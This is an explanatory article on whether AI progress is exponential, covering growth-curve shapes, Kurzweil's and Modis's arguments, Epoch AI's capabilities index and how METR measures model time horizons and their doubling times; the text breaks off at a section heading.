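# Is AI progress exponential? How to judge the claim and the experts who dispute it

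## What it means to say that AI progress is exponential

AI progress is improvement in what artificial intelligence systems can do. People mostly measure it by scoring frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Calling this progress exponential means that some measured quantity grows by the same factor in each equal span of time. For example, it might double every seven months, however large it has become.

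Most of the current argument is about one such quantity, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a chart of it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives the usual summary that, for certain software tasks, the horizon at 50% success has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and closer to every three or four months since 2024. Researchers, company heads and critics disagree about how long this growth can continue and how much it matters outside the tests.

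### The shapes that growth can take

Five curve shapes come up in the dispute. In the formulas, x is the quantity, x₀ is its starting value and t is the time since the start.

| Shape | Formula | On an ordinary scale | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x = x₀ + kt, where k is the amount added per unit of time | A straight line | A curve that rises ever more slowly |
| Exponential | x = x₀ · 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time | A curve that gets ever steeper | A straight line |
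| Superexponential | x = x₀ · 2^n(t), where the number of doublings n(t) rises faster and faster | A curve that steepens even more sharply | A curve that bends upward |
| Sigmoid (logistic curve) | x = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness | A stretched S | A line that starts straight, bends over and goes flat |
| Stepwise | x = x₀ · f₁ · f₂ · …, with one factor for each jump so far | Stairs | Stairs, with equal risers for equal factors |

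A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal factors, so 1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives the example of the early Internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. Both are two doublings, so they look identical on a logarithmic chart. On an ordinary chart, the earlier growth is too small to see, so the later growth looks sudden. An exponential has no "knee", or moment when it takes off. As Modis (2012) points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the apparent knee moves whenever the vertical scale changes.

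Growth is superexponential when its doubling time gets shorter. Such growth can reach infinity in a finite time, which exponential growth cannot. Bess's *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* gives an example in which the first doubling takes 14 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The fifteenth doubling takes less than eight hours and comes just short of 28 years after the start. Since 14, 7, 3.5 and so on add up to 28, infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains that "singularity" is the mathematical word for a growth rate that goes to infinity like this. An exponential has a finite value and growth rate at every date, and so do milder superexponentials, whose doubling times shrink more slowly.

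In a sigmoid, a quantity grows in proportion both to its current size and to the room left under its ceiling. While the quantity is small, the curve is almost exponential. The gains are largest at the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and shrink after that. The doubling time starts to lengthen long before then, but only slightly at first. When the quantity is at a fraction p of its ceiling, its doubling time is 1/(1 − p) times the original, so at 13% of the ceiling a four-month doubling time has lengthened to about 4.6 months. Published estimates of the recent doubling time for AI already differ by that much. Modis found that an exponential fits the cumulative output of American oil from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does. The two fits diverge only after 1951, when production was at about 20% of its eventual ceiling.

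Stepwise progress consists of long stretches of slow change with jumps in between, for instance when a new method arrives. Scott Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten). Three or four generations of engine each improved up to a limit before a better one took over, until ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. On a logarithmic chart, steps of equal height at equal intervals look like a straight line from a distance, while a single step near the end of the data looks like the start of an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone are consistent with one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

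### What a doubling time implies

If the length of task a model can do doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. Because d is in the exponent, a modest disagreement about it becomes a very large one within a few years. Suppose the best model can do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, or two working days. With a four-month doubling time, three years contain 9 doublings, a factor of 512, and the 16 hours become 8,192, or about four working years. With a seven-month doubling time, three years contain a little over 5 doublings, a factor of about 35, and the 16 hours become about 565, or fourteen working weeks. If the task length instead grew linearly, by 16 hours every four months, it would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, after three years.

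Mistakes about the starting point matter much less. If the true figure today is 12 hours rather than 16, every later milestone comes four tenths of a doubling time later, which is under two months at the faster pace and about three at the slower. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox therefore advises policymakers to watch the curve's slope more than its current point.

By the same arithmetic, exponential growth can close a large gap within a few years. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test results badly overstate what AI does in practice, but he notes that even a hundredfold gap is only 7 doublings. Those would take 28 months at the faster pace and about four years at the slower one. This holds only if performance in practice grows as fast as performance on tests, and Naam's main argument is that it does not.

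### Kurzweil's law and the S-curve objection

The claim predates the models it now describes. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, proposed a "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and argued for it at length in a 2001 essay. Each stage of a technology provides better tools for making the next, and success attracts more money, so in his view the rate of progress itself rises exponentially. His main evidence was a chart of speed per $1,000 for 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

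Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth, which is one kind of superexponential growth. (His assumptions do lead to a double exponential, but the formula he prints grows more slowly because its exponent increases only with the square of time.) He measured computing per dollar, though, and he says that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with growth curves, argues that real growth never stays exponential and that every apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He estimates that the two become impossible to confuse at about 13% of the ceiling, where the exponential is 15% above the S-curve. By then, growth can continue only about sevenfold before reaching the ceiling, or fewer than three doublings.

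Kurzweil had already agreed that any single technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he argued that a new technology takes over each time an old one nears its limit, and he counted integrated circuits as the fifth in this series. Modis replies that the successive S-curves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

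Modis is right that every real exponential ends, but he is much less helpful on when. The sevenfold figure helps only someone who already knows that the process has reached 13% of its ceiling, and early data give poor estimates of the ceiling, as his own chapter shows. He fits one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it appears from his chart to level off near ten billion. He fits another to data going back to the time of Christ, and its ceiling is 1,750 billion, give or take 75%. Kurzweil's argument has a similar gap. Computing has moved from one technology to the next four times, but that doesn't guarantee a fifth transition, or that it would come in time to keep the line straight.

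### Four claims in one word

Much of the present quarrel repeats this exchange with better data. It is also more confused than it needs to be, because "exponential" now does duty for four different claims:

1. The past data fit an exponential.
2. The trend will continue for a stated time.
3. The trend is speeding up.
4. The effects on the world grow equally fast.

The claim that an exponential fits past data is the easiest to check, because anyone can try other curves on the existing record. David Rein of METR makes this claim in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), where he says an exponential fits the growing length of tasks very well over roughly five years.

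A claim that exponential growth will continue is a forecast, and a good fit to past data can't establish it. An oil analyst in 1951 had ninety years of data that fit an exponential well, but the fit couldn't show how long the growth would last. The forecast needs an account of what drives the growth, and an end date. If the speaker names no period, "AI progress is exponential" can never turn out wrong. A testable version would be "the horizon will double every four months until the end of 2028."

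Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so strictly speaking, a trend that is speeding up is not a simple exponential. People often claim both at once. Fox calls the growth exponential, then shows a bend in 2024 on a logarithmic chart, where the doubling time drops from about 7 months to about 3.5. The bend could be a switch from one exponential to a faster one, in which case forecasts should use the 3.5-month doubling time. Or the growth could be superexponential, in which case the doubling time should keep falling. Both readings describe the past about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts.

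The claim about effects also depends on how test scores translate into consequences, and the two need not rise in proportion. If each doubling of the time horizon were worth the same amount to the economy, exponential growth in the horizon would produce only linear growth in value. The journalist Derek Thompson takes METR's chart seriously and, based on it, expects AI to be more chaotic than sceptics believe and "less economically impactful than most AI boosters predict".

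So a person can accept the fit to past data and reject the rest without contradiction. Williams comes close to doing so. He treats the measured trends as real and argues that the best sceptical arguments count against the predicted speed and scale of change, not its direction.

The people in the dispute fall into four rough camps. Some extrapolate from past trends. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone outside the companies' leadership had expected too little, including Todd himself in his "continuation of trend" figures. Others expect progress to level off, or at least expect rising costs to slow it. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of progress has cost more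 than the last.

Another group expects AI progress to accelerate as AI systems speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Others, including Naam, accept the test results but doubt how far they generalize. METR's latest update gives this group some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential gains continue, but that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The groups overlap, and Naam also argues from diminishing returns.

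### The order of the questions

The best way to judge the claim is to start with the quantity said to be growing, because the same progress can look exponential in one unit and linear in another. The next step is to check how it was measured, including the tasks, the success rate and the size of the error. It is worth comparing an exponential with other curves on the same data only after these checks. Several curves will usually fit, and the choice between them then depends on whether money and computing power can keep growing and whether AI is already speeding up its own development. After that, one can check whether the gains on tests appear in real work. The experts are best left until last, when the reader knows which of the four claims each of them is disputing and can score their past predictions, and those of surveys and forecasting panels, against what happened.

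## Settle which quantity is supposed to grow

The same frontier models produce three different curves, depending on what the vertical axis measures. Their scores on a single hard benchmark start near zero, rise quickly and then flatten. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, rise in a nearly straight line. Their time horizons, as measured by METR, grow exponentially. People can therefore find a chart to support the claim that progress is levelling off, steady or explosive. But the charts are consistent with each other, and a little arithmetic can convert one into another.

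### Scores with a ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the table of OpenAI's results that Vellum reproduces. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, the company rounds this to 98% and calls the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the top to separate good models from better ones. (The two ends of this curve come from slightly different tests, because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026.)

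The curve has to flatten from here because no model can get more than 100% of the answers right. Astra's successor can add only 2.4 points, however good it is. The curve would flatten even if the models' mathematical ability were accelerating. The S-curves that Modis fits to oil and population, by contrast, flatten because something in the world runs short.

Even before scores reach the ceiling, whether progress seems to slow depends on the unit. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 75%, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88%. The scores rose 13 points in a month and a half, but the next 10 points, up to Astra, took almost three months, so progress seems to have slowed by more than half. Measured in right answers per wrong answer, the three models got 3, 7 and 41,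 which is growth by a factor of about 1.8 a month in both periods. This measure isn't definitive either, because Astra was about one problem short of a perfect score. If it had missed one more, its 41 would have been about 20, and growth would have slowed in this unit too.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its data on three mathematics tests show that progress over the same period can look very different depending on the test. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 are the easier tiers of the collection above.

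| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% | 130 |
| o1-mini (high) | September 2024 | – | 47% | 1% | 137 |
| o3-mini (high) | January 2025 | – | 77% | 11% | 140 |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% | 150 |

On the competition problems alone, progress appeared to leap in the summer of 2024 and slow in 2025. FrontierMath showed no progress in the summer of 2024, then rapid progress in 2025. GSM8K scores had almost no room to improve after GPT-4.

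### How ECI combines the benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind ECI. It adapts item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

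expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 extra ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. If ECI rose at a constant rate, progress would look like a slow climb on WeirdML and a sudden breakthrough on ARC-AGI.

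A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the observed scores. This works because different models took some of the same benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME, so the mock AIME must be much harder. A later model that scored 47% on the mock AIME must then be much more capable than GPT-4, and than any model that struggled with GSM8K, even if it never took GSM8K. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than a fifth of the possible pairings, so they relied on chains of comparisons like this one to link models that had taken different benchmarks.

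The scores can't determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is, so whoever builds the scale has to choose both. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Neither does doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense questions, to zero and its slope to one, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126. GPT-5 is therefore 66% above GPT-4 on the first scale and 19% above it on the second, but neither percentage is meaningful because both depend on these arbitrary choices.

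Differences can still mean something. On the published scale, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year, in a straight line, since September 2024. That was when the first reasoning models came out, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI had earlier put the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024. (Both analyses find slower growth before that, which matters for the later question of whether progress has sped up.)

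Small differences in score deserve less trust. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than five months of progress. Old scores also change when Epoch refits the index with new data. GPT-4 scores 126 in Epoch's table and 122 in a later chart by Globaia. Scores from different editions of the index therefore shouldn't go on the same chart.

A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If a company improves its models mainly at coding, their scores will rise faster on an index with more coding tests.

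### Why "exponential" needs a real zero

Measurement theorists distinguish scales by how much their numbers mean.

| Scale | What has meaning | What one can change without losing it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Anything that keeps the order | A ranking of models |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of gaps | The zero and the unit | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, gaps and multiples | The unit only | Length, weight, working time |

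Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor, so the quantity must be measured on a scale where ratios are meaningful. A rise from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number of degrees, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. Eight hours of work is twice as long as four, whether measured in hours or seconds.

On an ordinal scale, where only the ranking has meaning, even the general shape of a curve is a matter of choice. Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a test, which is exponential growth. The base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a straight line. The square roots of the logarithms are about 0, 1, 1.4 and 1.7, a curve that flattens. All three versions rank the models in the same order, so the data can't show which curve is right.

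An interval scale allows somewhat more. If the gaps between ECI scores are meaningful, we can say that progress is steady, or that this year's gain is twice last year's. We can also ask whether the gains grow by a constant factor, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests such a curve, among others. But it makes no sense to say that ECI "has doubled" or to give it a doubling time.

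### From a straight line to an exponential

The time horizon does have a real zero and meaningful multiples, and it is closely related to ECI. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's horizons for the same models. A straight line from ability to the logarithm of the horizon accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. It doesn't give a success rate, but *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the same figure for the horizon at 80% success.

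If ECI rises by 15 points a year and each five-point rise doubles the horizon, the horizon doubles every four months.

| Months from the start | ECI | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 × the starting length |
| 4 | 155 | 2 × |
| 8 | 160 | 4 × |
| 12 | 165 | 8 × |
| 24 | 180 | 64 × |

The ECI column grows linearly and the horizon column exponentially, yet both describe the same models on the same dates. If E is the ECI score and H the horizon, then H = H₀ · 2^((E − E₀)/5), so adding a constant amount to E multiplies H by a constant factor. A sceptic who cites ECI as proof that progress is "only linear" is therefore looking at the same trend as an enthusiast who cites METR's chart as proof that it is exponential.

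If ECI began to accelerate, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. For this reason, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before comparing it with ECI, and notes that an exponential fitted to that logarithm means double-exponential growth in the horizon.

*The Real World vs the Graphs* mistakenly attributes the link to design, describing ECI as made to reflect exponential growth. The fit doesn't use dates, computing power or task lengths, so neither the straight line nor the five-point rule was built in. The match isn't a complete surprise, though, because METR fits a similar S-shaped formula with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

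Five points per doubling is a rough average for past models, and any error in it changes the doubling time in proportion. At 15 points a year, the doubling time is 3.2 months if a doubling takes four points and 4.8 months if it takes six. The original formula in Ho and colleagues implies about 4.5 points. Using ECI to estimate horizons that METR hasn't measured also assumes that the rule holds well beyond the models it was derived from.

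### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some curves seem to show abilities appearing suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted scores against the computing power used in training. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of computing power and then rose abruptly. If abilities arrive this way, nobody can predict the next one by extending a curve.

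Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of these jumps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it passes about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it passes 35% of the time, and at 99% it passes 90% of the time, so steady improvement on the steps shows up as a jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, the gains became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

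That settled many of the cases, but not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of curves found that three measures, including ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, made a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived. Partial credit can't explain away this jump as easily, because those two measures have no ceiling and draw on many tasks.

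A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can also matter a great deal in practice. A company that needs all ten steps done correctly has little use for a model that passes 11% of the time but may rely heavily on one that passes 90%. The scoring reply does show that anyone who had tracked success on the individual steps could have predicted the jump.

### Does general capability have a scale at all?

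Gregory Lewis, a researcher, argues that none of these measures is a good vertical axis for AI capability in general. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another. But it can show how much better only if equal gaps in the score stand for equal gaps in what people care about, and he sees no reason to believe they do.

Lewis accepts that ECI handles differences in difficulty between benchmarks. But the gaps between its scores depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped formula, apart from its position and slope. Other formulas could fit the data about as well and give different gaps. Lewis concedes that this choice probably matters little for the broad trend. He worries more about benchmark designers, who aim at whatever current models can almost do. Since 2024 they have produced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning,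 which are the strengths of reasoning models. An index built from these tests may climb faster partly because the tests have shifted towards what these models do well. Epoch says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but Lewis thinks the data can't establish this.

Lewis objects to the time horizon for a different reason. Hours are a ratio scale, but he doubts that they are proportional to ability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, those ten weeks would have brought more progress than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in the horizon, and that growth would reflect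 how long harder tasks take people as much as how AI is improving.

The best reply is that working time means something outside the test, whatever its relation to ability. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a task that takes a specialist two weeks is easier to picture than 165 ECI points. Lewis answers that a task has no fixed length, because a more skilled person finishes sooner. METR's own engineers were roughly ten times faster than the people it hired to time some tasks from its codebase. But if experts are ten times faster on every task, using their times divides every task length by ten and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the experts' advantage grew or shrank with the length of the task.

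Lewis is right about capability in general, and "AI capability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning until someone names a quantity. But his argument doesn't refute the narrower claim that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete is doubling every few months. That claim would still be meaningful, and could be true, even if the doubling came from steady improvement in some deeper ability.

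### Questions to put to any chart

1. What is the unit, and does zero mean none of it? If not, ignore any percentage growth or doubling time.
2. Is the vertical axis logarithmic? If it is, a straight line means exponential growth. On an ordinary axis like ECI's, it doesn't.
3. Can the score go above its current level? If the best model is already near 100%, look for a harder test before concluding that progress has slowed.
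4. Does a nearly correct answer earn anything? If not, ask for the success rate on individual steps before treating a jump as a new ability.
5. Did the test change along the way? Corrected problems, new benchmarks and a refitted index can all move the line while the models stay the same.
6. Did anyone measure the latest point directly, or convert it from another scale? A converted point needs its conversion rate and the range of models behind it.

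## Check how METR's time horizon is measured

METR's chart is the most cited evidence for exponential progress. METR estimates each model's time horizon from how often the model succeeds on a set of tasks and how long people need for the same tasks. Some errors in this process multiply every horizon by the same factor, which moves the whole line up or down without changing the doubling time. Errors that affect only some of the models change the line's slope, and therefore the doubling time. Critics of the chart often don't say which kind of error they have found.

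### From tasks to a trend line

METR starts by choosing tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with about 170 tasks, and the suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228. Most are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and each comes with a program that scores the result. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025). A long task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

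METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Typically, about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

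The model gets the same instructions, plus a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. METR now launches six runs per task. The original study used about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The testing software makes some difference. When METR moved to a new system in January 2026, o3's horizon on identical tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, although both changes were well inside the margins of error.

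Next, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the S-shaped formula behind ECI, with log₂ h in place of ability and log₂ t in place of difficulty. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Finally, METR plots each model's h on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line through the models that were at the frontier when they came out. The slope of this line gives the doubling time.

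The forum user shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, argues that the straight line follows almost automatically from the logistic formula. The argument is partly right. Task lengths from one second to about 30 hours span some 17 doublings, so if the 228 tasks were spread evenly across them, each doubling would contain about 14. A model that solved 14 more tasks than its predecessor would have roughly twice the horizon, so solving new tasks at a steady rate would look like exponential growth. But the formula doesn't make the rate steady. If models stopped solving new tasks, the line would go flat. METR's curves also don't use release dates, as the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so the exponential pattern is a finding and not an assumption.

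### One model worked through

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is enough to calculate the slope, β. The function σ equals 80% when its input is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Going from 289 minutes to 27 takes log₂(289/27), or about 3.42, halvings. So β × 3.42 = 1.39, and β is about 0.41 per doubling.

With that slope, the formula predicts about 95% success on two-minute tasks, 69% on 75-minute tasks, 40% on 9.5-hour tasks and 31% on 19-hour tasks. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, with no length at which the model suddenly stops being useful.

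A curve this shallow also makes the 50% point hard to locate. If the model's success rate were 10 points higher on long tasks, its horizon would be about twice as long. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January 2026 list of the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

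### The doubling times so far

| Published | Period or task suite | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | 207 days |
| January 2026 | Models since 2019 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | New suite with longer tasks | About 3.6 months, or 110 days |

The January figures come from METR (2026), which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. For models since 2023, the new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, because the time horizon estimates for GPT-4 fell while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The long-run doubling time of 196 days hardly changed, but METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

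In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less, which made the trend slightly less steep.

The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months (110 days) and reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time is longer than January's figure for models since 2024 and shorter than the one for models since 2023. The tasks and models have changed since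 January, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown or an acceleration.

The table below shows how the horizons of leading models have grown. The first five values are from January, before the correction that lowered Opus 4.5's horizon to 293 minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
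| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

In the January list, Kwa still stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months. At that rate, the best model would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the best model would reach one month in the spring of 2027.

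### Errors that shift the whole line

The people METR hires start each task without knowing the project, much like a new employee or freelancer. The horizons would be shorter if they were based on the times of employees who know the code, such as METR's own engineers. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and biased, because METR recruited from its own peers.

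Other choices make the horizons too short. For example, METR leaves out failed human attempts, even though someone giving up after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. When the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically too long or too short by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An AI wrote nearly all the code for this check, so the results deserve some caution, but METR also found that random errors in the human times had little effect on the trend.

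A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. At the recent pace, an error of that size would move a forecast by a little over four months.

### The 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks METR's 50% success threshold is too low. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the chart reached 16 hours, he argues that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address. He says Mythos may have nearly exhausted METR's tasks at 50%, but there is still plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%.

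Marcus is right about the level. Opus 4.5's horizon was almost eleven times shorter at 80% than at 50%. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of five and a half. If the horizon doubles every four months, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about ten to fourteen months. This roughly fits the record, since *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes at 50% in December 2024, and Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes at 80% in November 2025.

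The higher bar leaves the doubling time alone only if the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. METR says the two trends are very similar, and over several years they are. But between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon went only from 25 to 27 minutes. This may be partly an artefact of the formula, which has only two adjustable numbers. When a model improves on very long tasks, the whole fitted curve gets flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even if the model has got no worse at anything. METR therefore warns that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate. Jonas Moss goes further in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), where he argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. (He also finds that several other curves fit the trend as well as an exponential.)

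METR's method can't measure time horizons at very high reliability. Extending the formula to 99% gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, which is not a credible figure. METR estimates that measuring this properly would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. So Marcus is also right that nobody knows whether the trend holds at 99%.

The 50% figure is an average across tasks, many of which a model either always completes or always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%. A company with a recurring job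 can therefore test whether a model does it reliably. Marcus's objection is much stronger for one-off work whose result is hard to check.

### Errors that can tilt the line

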